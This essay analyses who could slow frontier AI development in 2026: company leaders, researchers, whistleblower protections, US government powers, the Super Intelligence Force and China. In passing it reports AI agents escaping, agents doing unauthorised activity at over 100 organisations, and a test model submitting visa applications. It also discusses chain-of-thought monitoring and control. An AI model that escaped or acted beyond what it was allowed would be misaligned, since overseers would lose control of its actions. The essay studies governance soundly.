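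Such testimony comes from people with a large stake in the answer. An executive who says that nobody can slow down alone has an excuse for not doing it, and rules that bind every company might suit the leading one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but notes that his company was winning the race when he asked for it to slow down, and was preparing to list its shares. Karpf thinks it is more important to ask why an industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei partly agrees. According to thezvi, he wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

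What the companies did is better evidence than what their leaders said. Anthropic slowed down alone in November, but it delayed pretraining by only six weeks and the use of each new frontier model in capabilities research by only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly small. He imagines that an accelerating company needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. The waits would then total 84 days, compared with about 12 to 18 months if each lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The pretraining delay is also incomplete, because UA.News reports that smaller research projects continue.

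Amodei's answer to the problem of acting alone is what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to match the outside evaluators fits this account, though the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a reason of its own. Amodei admits the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, so it is unclear whether the method slows anyone. A practice that helps a company recruit will spread more easily than one that makes it lose its lead.

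### Rivals, investors, suppliers and courts

Rivals limit a leader most when they are close behind. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, Amodei and Altman together could set much of the pace, provided they trusted each other and the law allowed it. They could also keep each other from slowing down, because each would need to know that the other had really stopped. The eleven-day pause shows how little a rival can verify, since its end became public three weeks late.

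Ordinary shareholders can't vote Anthropic's founders out, but they can sell their shares or refuse to buy more. The November delay did not seem to worry them, as the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day and index funds had to buy it. Anthropic had told investors in advance that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which makes it harder for them to complain that they were misled when it does.

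Suppliers of computing power have a different kind of influence. Anthropic has a special class of shares for strategic business partners that carries no general voting rights, so investing doesn't give these partners a say in running the company. But a company that buys its computing power from others must keep paying for it, and NDTV Profit put Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion. Commitments on that scale make a long pause expensive even if no supplier objects to it. A supplier could also refuse to provide more chips or set its own conditions, but one that earns its money from AI companies would usually want them to use more computing power.

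Executives have a reason to be careful if they expect their company to lose a lawsuit over harm its AI causes. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI legislation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations may have grounds to sue. But the courts will decide such cases long after the event, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent against the largest disasters, and for executives who believe that a few months' lead will be worth more than any damages.

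### Would another executive have done the same?

One could accept everything so far and still think that executives have little power of their own because competition forces their decisions. On this view, an executive who slows development loses customers, staff and money to a rival, and if she persists, the owners replace her. The same models then arrive a little later or from a different company. By Dahl's measure, her power over a pause would be close to zero, because a typical replacement would be about as likely to pause.

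Some events of 2026 fit this view. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI's two training pauses were short, and both followed incidents that might have made any management stop and check its defences. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products while it talked about slowing down, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay.

But the argument holds only if owners can replace a chief executive for moving too slowly, and at several of these companies outside investors cannot. The founders and the trust choose Anthropic's board, the foundation chooses OpenAI's, and Zuckerberg and Musk control most of the votes in their own companies. These structures protect reckless leaders as well as cautious ones, and make it more likely that a leader's personal judgement affects what the company does.

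Two of Anthropic's decisions are also hard to explain by competition. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The November delay set the company back at least six more weeks, and he said no incident had forced that delay. A rival with the same information might have gone ahead in both cases. We can't be sure, because nobody has seen Anthropic under another leader, and in 2023 Amodei himself saw no point in a pause. The state of the technology clearly influences his decisions, but it seems to leave him some choice.

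Company leaders probably have the most freedom to slow down when their company is in front. However fast AI is progressing, a company with a three-month lead can delay by six weeks and still be ahead. A leader whose company is level with a rival has no lead to give up, and one whose company is behind may see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. The same person might therefore act cautiously at a leading company and race at one that is level or behind.

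Amodei and Altman have both promised more than a delay. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met, and thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he had been wrong. So far, the evidence suggests only that executives can delay a release or a training run by weeks or months. Such delays would hardly matter over a decade, but if the intelligence explosion took only months, a delay as long as the one for Mythos could last for all of it.

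## How much leverage do researchers and other staff have, and how long does it last?

A chief executive can order a training run, but she needs other people to design it, run it and tell her how the model behaves. This gives her staff four kinds of influence. They can leave, which hurts if she can't replace them. They know things about the systems that she doesn't. They set many technical defaults, such as which tests a model must pass, what monitoring captures and what the model specification says. They can also tell the public or the government what they have seen. The threat to leave has had the most dramatic success so far, when OpenAI's staff used it to help reverse their chief executive's dismissal within five days.

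### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and told the staff little more. On Monday Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft promised all of them jobs at matching pay. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

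The board had formal authority to dismiss Altman, but it lost to people who controlled the labour and resources OpenAI needed. If the staff had left, the directors would have been running a company with almost no employees. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because Microsoft had the computers, the money and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to look for jobs separately, and many might have waited to see what their colleagues did.

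The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A demand to slow down research would lack most of these advantages. It would divide the staff and might lower the value of their shares. A rival that hired them would want them to continue the same research, so their departure would weaken one company without slowing the field much. In 2023 the staff also used their power to support a chief executive, so the episode is poor evidence that they could restrain one.

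### Knowledge and technical defaults

A few well-informed people can also have influence, but a company can remove them more easily than it can remove 700 people. OpenAI's reasoning models, which it introduced in late 2024, write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. These steps give researchers clues about how a model reached its answer. Three of OpenAI's safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worried that new designs might make models more capable but harder to understand, and they raised this concern inside the company.

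In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The team suspected them of leaking details of model designs to an outside safety researcher. A week later the company fired them. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not punish them for raising concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. In an open letter, they warned that the firings might have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

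Outsiders can't tell which account is right. On either account, the researchers' real authority depended on access that the company could withdraw. Once they lost that access, their knowledge would go out of date.

Few outsiders could replace these researchers as a source of warnings. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to that of employees, but told employees not to share model architectures with them because it considered the risk of leaks too high. Anthropic's staff can therefore tell whether the next design will still have readable reasoning, but even a well-placed evaluator may not be able to.

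Defaults can outlast the people who set them. If a company builds several generations of models on a design whose reasoning nobody can read, a later board can't simply order its engineers to read it. A model specification is easier to change but may have wider effects. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Whoever drafts the answer could affect the behaviour of every copy of the model, and they think that norms set early could carry over to far more capable systems. But the drafter's influence lasts only until somebody more senior wants a different answer, which will probably happen on a question like this.

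### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

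The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list, records 1,134 names on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. The table compares the response at three companies with the letter that OpenAI's staff signed in 2023. The 2026 figures come from Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and are approximate because each company's staff count comes from LinkedIn.

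| Staff | Letter | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinstate Altman or we may leave (2023) | Over 700 of about 770 | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | 546 of 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | 350 of 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | 199 of 10,219 | 1.9% |

The 2026 signatories made no threats, and their leaders largely agreed with them. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can make executives do something they don't want to do. Even so, 267 of the first day's signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, which is striking for a statement that their own bosses had signed. Some may have feared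 abuse from strangers more than trouble at work.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter played down the danger. Its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Zvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it because it let people who disagree about the size of the risk all sign. As a result, the signatories have agreed on very little that they could insist on together.

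The letter's effects on policy are hard to find. Two members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable AI systems, five days before the letter appeared. The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and the shape of any AI legislation remained unclear after the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The letter may have had more effect inside the industry. Amodei's September essay used the letter's language, but he had signed the letter and might have written the essay anyway. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. If a researcher would refuse to build something only if people at rival companies refused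 too, she now knows that hundreds of them share her worry.

### Resignations and the protection of whistleblowers

Staff who can't persuade their company can leave and say why. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did so in February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists his resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown a few days later among the pressures on Congress. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

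Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such protests work because companies fear losing the staff and recruits they need. He also thinks these protests will matter more as AI progress speeds up, because there will often be no time to wait for legislation. But each employee can resign only once, and after leaving she learns no more than other outsiders.

Speaking out can also be expensive. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity when he left his research job at OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced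 Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

California's SB 53 has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It protects employees who report that a frontier developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority inside the company, but not to journalists or outside researchers. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the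 risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who found the same evidence would probably not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments.

No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover all current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to get it passed quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. Anthropic's staff may have gained some protection when the company listed its shares, because federal law shields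 employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A false statement about safety in a prospectus could count as such fraud.

Even a good law does little to protect employees who can't prove why they were fired. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. A court may eventually settle such a case, but probably long after the decision the employee objected to.

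### Does automation end this leverage?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that machine-learning researchers have a lot of influence now because they can choose whom to work for. They could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they should do this soon, because most of their influence will disappear once AI has automated their research. The argument holds only if researchers are scarce enough to have bargaining power, they can agree on what to demand, and automation ends that scarcity.

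Good AI researchers are scarce at present. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says that each is worth tens of millions of dollars, and suggests that a company would negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to walk out. US labour law already protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, which plainly include the automation of their own jobs. The essay also proposes deals between staff at different companies. If Altman said that OpenAI had to adopt a design that was hard to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise get there first, his researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse it too. The essay predicts that such deals would attract less antitrust scrutiny than an agreement between the companies. But the labour law excludes supervisors and managers, which many senior researchers are, and a court might not accept that a pact to slow down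 research is about working conditions. Even without legal protection, though, researchers who are this hard to replace would keep much of their leverage.

Agreement among staff is harder to find. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises interviews that Axios conducted in November, in which some researchers were confident that people will always be able to control AI and others wanted all training of new models to stop. A few dozen people in the right teams might have enough leverage as a bloc, but they would still have to decide what the company must not do and notice when it had done it.

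Whether automation takes away the scarcity depends on how human and AI work fit together. Suppose AI systems do a share s of a company's research and a fraction f of the staff stop working. If the two kinds of work simply add up, the company loses

(1 − s) × f

of its output. When AI does a quarter of the work, roughly the share that Anthropic reported in August, a walkout by half the staff costs the company 37.5%. When AI does 90%, the same walkout costs 5%, and executives could wait it out.

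The work may not add up in this way. If every large experiment needs a person to approve it and check the results, and only twenty people can do this, those twenty can stop everything even when s is 0.9. They could also do more damage than any researcher can today, because each day of stoppage loses more progress when progress is faster. The leverage of the remaining staff could therefore keep rising until shortly before the company stops needing them, and then collapse. Someone who waits for the moment of greatest leverage may miss it, because there will be no clear signal that it has passed.

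As coders lose influence, the people who supervise, secure and evaluate AI systems may gain it. Anthropic moved technical staff into such work during its November delay. But a company needs coders until something else can write its code, whereas it can delete a supervisor's approval step unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires a human check. Executives who need only twenty people can also choose the twenty most loyal, or pay them enough to stay.

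Employees who can prove wrongdoing, such as their company hiding a dangerous test result, have leverage even if AI systems could do their jobs, provided somebody outside the company can still act on the evidence. Automation threatens this leverage by reducing the number of witnesses. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the probability that it gets out is 98% with 200 people but 18% with ten. A leak from a group of ten is also much easier to trace, which would probably make each person less likely to reveal the secret.

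MacAskill and Moorhouse are probably right about the threat to withhold research labour, and their conclusion that researchers should organise early follows from it. The argument is weaker for oversight staff and witnesses, whose influence depends more on what the law requires and how many people the company lets in.

### Does the job change the company or the person?

This assumes some staff would want to resist their employer. People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether those who join a frontier company to make it safer succeed, or whether the company changes them.

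Opponents say that such a company's main product is more capable AI, and that most of its safety work either helps to sell the product or provides an excuse for continuing. Training models on human feedback, for example, began as safety research and made chatbots marketable. In their view, a new recruit won't see the most sensitive information, and the cautious people who tried to steer these companies from within have mostly lost or left. They also doubt that staying inside to raise the alarm will work. The evidence will rarely be as clear to outsiders as it is to the employee who has it, so she may keep waiting for stronger evidence.

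Defenders reply that nobody can make a company's models safe if everyone who knows how refuses to work there, and that safety research done elsewhere is useless unless someone inside adopts it. They also argue that if frontier companies have even a modest chance of building superintelligence safely, a person who raises that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point does enormous good. Opponents answer that the same person may also speed the company up, leaving less time for safety work everywhere else. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the companies' present methods could ever work, since someone who thinks they can't will see little point in improving them.

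In a 2023 review, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours thought that a good employee could become part of an organisation's "conscience", but that only very senior people were likely to influence many specific decisions. Some of the experts it consulted warned that people come to share the views of those around them without ever hearing an argument they would have accepted beforehand. 80,000 Hours advised readers to keep up with safety researchers elsewhere and to save enough money to be able to leave.

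Neither side has much evidence beyond anecdotes. The differences in the table could mean that Anthropic makes its staff more worried about AI, or that worried people apply to Anthropic. Many employees also own shares in their company, which makes their motives harder to judge. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to give his equity away. A better test would be to ask the same people the same questions before they join and every year afterwards.

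Employees usually need years to become senior enough to influence particular decisions, but their views can drift within months. If AI research is automated soon, someone who joins a company now in a junior role may adopt its outlook without ever gaining much say in what it does.

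## Would heads of government and national security officials take over?

Company leaders and their staff make the early decisions, but a government could in principle overrule them. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that this will happen. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, because no government would leave such a powerful weapon to a start-up. He did not think this had to mean outright nationalisation, since the companies might stay private and work for the government as arms manufacturers do, or agree to merge their efforts under its supervision.

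The argument for a government takeover depends on four premises: advanced AI becomes decisive for military and cyber power, the state notices, it has the legal means to take control, and it uses them in time. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the chance of acting in time is only 40%, the total falls to about 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a takeover can be doubtful even if every step looks likely.

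Some influential people believe that AI will be decisive in war. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* quotes a memo from early 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first warfighting force". The case is strongest for cyberattacks, which need only software. In physical warfare, an army would still have to build, test and supply any weapons that AI designed. But a president who believes AI will be decisive has the same reason to take over even if that belief is wrong.

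Rivalry between states adds to that reason. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals could respond by sabotaging its AI projects with cyberattacks or, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and warns that a crash US programme to build superintelligence would invite such attacks. If this is right, heads of government and intelligence chiefs would have to decide whether to disable a foreign training run, even if they never controlled a laboratory themselves. But their spies would need to notice the rival's progress in time, which could be hard if most of it came from better software on existing chips, because the data centre might look unchanged from outside.

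Governments have similar trouble within their own countries. The Trump administration is clearly aware of AI in general, but particular experiments are much harder to notice. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies disclosed several escapes by AI agents only weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

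### What could officials compel?

The US executive has several legal powers that officials can use without new legislation. The table lists those most relevant to an AI company.

| Instrument | What officials can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Companies must put defence orders first; officials can allocate scarce supplies and demand information | No clear power to choose executives or stop research |
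| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | After declaring an emergency, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Export controls | A company needs a licence to send certain chips, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to share such knowledge with some foreign staff | Americans can usually go on using the technology at home |
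| Classification | Officials decide who may see information that the government owns or controls | Hard to apply to research that a company pays for itself |
| Procurement | Officials set the terms for suppliers and exclude those that refuse them | A company can give up the contract |

Most of these powers help officials obtain AI or keep it from foreigners, and are poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in America. Officials might stop it indirectly, for example by allocating the company's chips to defence work, but the company would probably sue. An older law on military conscription lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. The law covers "articles or materials", and nobody has tested whether an AI model is either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's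 steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, so a president who took over an AI laboratory without clear backing from Congress would have a weak legal case.

A standing power also matters only if its holder wants to use it. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The statute had not changed, but the government gave up a source of information it would need to notice an acceleration.

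Classification could shift power inside the government as well. If officials brought a company's research into a secret programme, legislators and outside evaluators without the right clearance could no longer question it. Many of the company's own researchers could also lose access, because foreign nationals rarely qualify for clearance. The officials who granted clearances would then control much of the agenda.

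### Owning, directing, licensing and persuading

A government can own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board. A government can also control a private company through direction or licensing. Under direction, the company carries out government orders, as General Motors did when it made ventilators during the Covid pandemic. Under licensing, the company needs an official's consent before it acts. Persuasion leaves the company free to refuse, though officials may hint at the consequences of refusing.

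Supporters of full government ownership include Ackerman (2026), whose *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution leads to calls for the state to manage or own the new technology in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth. Public ownership wouldn't settle who in the government directs the AI systems, and a head of government might use them to seize power.

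A government that nationalised a laboratory would get its chips and models, but the researchers could resign, and the government has few people who could replace them. Suppose the official in charge understands one in ten of the laboratory's research decisions, while its managers understand six in ten. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, the managers would effectively make 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the decisions, compared with 10% for the official. The official would have formal authority but little real authority. The official would have more real authority over a simple decision, such as whether to stop all training, because giving that order would not require understanding the research.

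Contracts with AI companies avoid much of the trouble of government ownership. The government gets the systems it wants, the company keeps its staff, and officials can blame the company if something goes wrong. A president would need a strong reason to prefer ownership, such as that a company refused to cooperate or could not keep foreign spies out.

Persuasion can take even less effort. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair. The first reports linked him to a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The board said it was not considering his return, but he was back 11 days after resigning. Trump said he had "convinced" the board (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

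The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over Nvidia. The law offers no clear way to install a chief executive, but one official said the government could use it to move more of the company's production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. The Pentagon says the discussions never happened. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened.

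By Dahl's measure, Trump's power over the board depends on how likely Huang's return was without Trump. The scandal was dragging down the stock market, and influential people in Silicon Valley wanted Huang back, so the board might have changed its mind anyway. It is also easier to restore a popular founder than to make a company stop something profitable. Still, the board reversed its position faster than a court could hold a first hearing on many orders. Persuasion also leaves little for anyone else to review. Three senators, two of them Republicans, demanded explanations, and Cook quotes two of the three asking which officials had advised the board.

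After Huang's return, Trump floated a federal stake in Nvidia, according to Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, which is hostile to both steps. By then, the government had influenced who ran the company without owning any of it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

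On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal decision on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets officials exclude a supplier whose products carry a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a separate statute, Section 3252.

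Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with different results, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside the designation under Section 3252, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. That act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motives, manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks.

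This reasoning could also apply to other frontier companies. Every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests and writes many of those refusals into its model specification. If such training can count as manipulation, defence officials have a legal basis for excluding any supplier whose model might refuse a task they consider lawful and necessary. They still can't rewrite the specification. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own work but does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

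The Pentagon did not get an unrestricted Claude, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, along with any work its products did for Pentagon contractors. Anthropic was valuable enough to afford losing a $200 million contract, but a smaller company, or one that depended on defence contractors, might have given in.

An official who can act first and defend the action later has a large advantage over a company that needs a court to undo it. Hegseth took four days to turn an announcement into a formal decision, which he justified by an "urgent national security interest". Yet his department gave itself about six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that it had come to depend on it. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost seven months after the announcement. If progress were ten times faster than today, that period would contain nearly six years' worth of advances at today's pace.

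It is less clear who was responsible for another interruption in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, and the model was then suspended for roughly 18 days. If an official ordered the suspension, the executive was able to withdraw a model that customers were already using, a stronger power than any the Pentagon used against Claude. If Anthropic suspended the model itself, even after officials raised concerns, the decision was formally the company's. The length of the suspension fits either account, so the suspension is weak evidence for a takeover unless an official issued an order with a legal basis.

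### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration turned to voluntary commitments. On the 29th, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, the companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, internal teams to run those controls, an independent committee to supervise the teams, and cooperation with independent outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and relies on persuasion.

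On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces his announcement. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the wider membership, and the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice among the outside participants.

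The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the federal government should play. Its charter calls for ways to improve the government's response under existing powers. Officials said it would treat the industry as the main manager of risk. It can make recommendations, but its reported mandate does not let it license a model or order a company to stop training. Its members can do more separately than the Force can as a body. Hegseth has already excluded a supplier, and Ferguson's commission is investigating several AI companies. Companies therefore have reason to take these officials' warnings seriously even without a new law.

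Almost at once, in October, the leaders warned AI companies against reporting incidents late or fixing them poorly, and said they would not accept a failure to "take responsibility" either. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

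Michael's job is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. On 12 November he told the Force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. If companies complied, this system could matter more than the Force's formal recommendations, because it would give information to people with the authority to act on it.

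The accord became more definite on 3 December, when administration officials met company representatives. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments. However, each company hires its own auditor, and the White House statement named no penalty for missing a deadline.

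The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI and is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Federal prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* expects this step to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to make their case. A body meant to coordinate the government can therefore slow its decisions.

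If the 120 days run from the adoption of the charter, the Force's report is due around 12 February 2027. At ten times today's pace, AI would make more than three years' worth of progress by then. The charter allows the Force's work to continue for longer or move to a permanent agency, but either body would still have to ask someone else to act. In a crisis, the president could call the companies without waiting for the report. This would work best if they were already willing to do what he wanted. A company that believed it was weeks away from superintelligence might delay complying, and he would then need an order that a court would uphold and people who could tell whether the company had obeyed it.

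Over a decade, the state could fix many of these weaknesses by hiring experts, asking Congress for clearer powers and building secure laboratories. If it had only months, it would have to work with the arrangements of late 2026, which give officials much more influence over a company's contracts and exports than over its research.

### Who would decide in China?

The Chinese state would face fewer legal obstacles. Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. He and the small Politburo Standing Committee would probably make any major decision about superintelligence, with advice from bodies such as the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, handles more routine regulation. It already requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before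 release, which is a form of licensing, but this requirement largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

Most leading Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are private companies. The Party has several ways to control them without full ownership. Larger companies have Party committees among their staff. State investors have taken stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of some technology companies, including ByteDance, with the right to appoint a director. Officials can also make their wishes known. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public.

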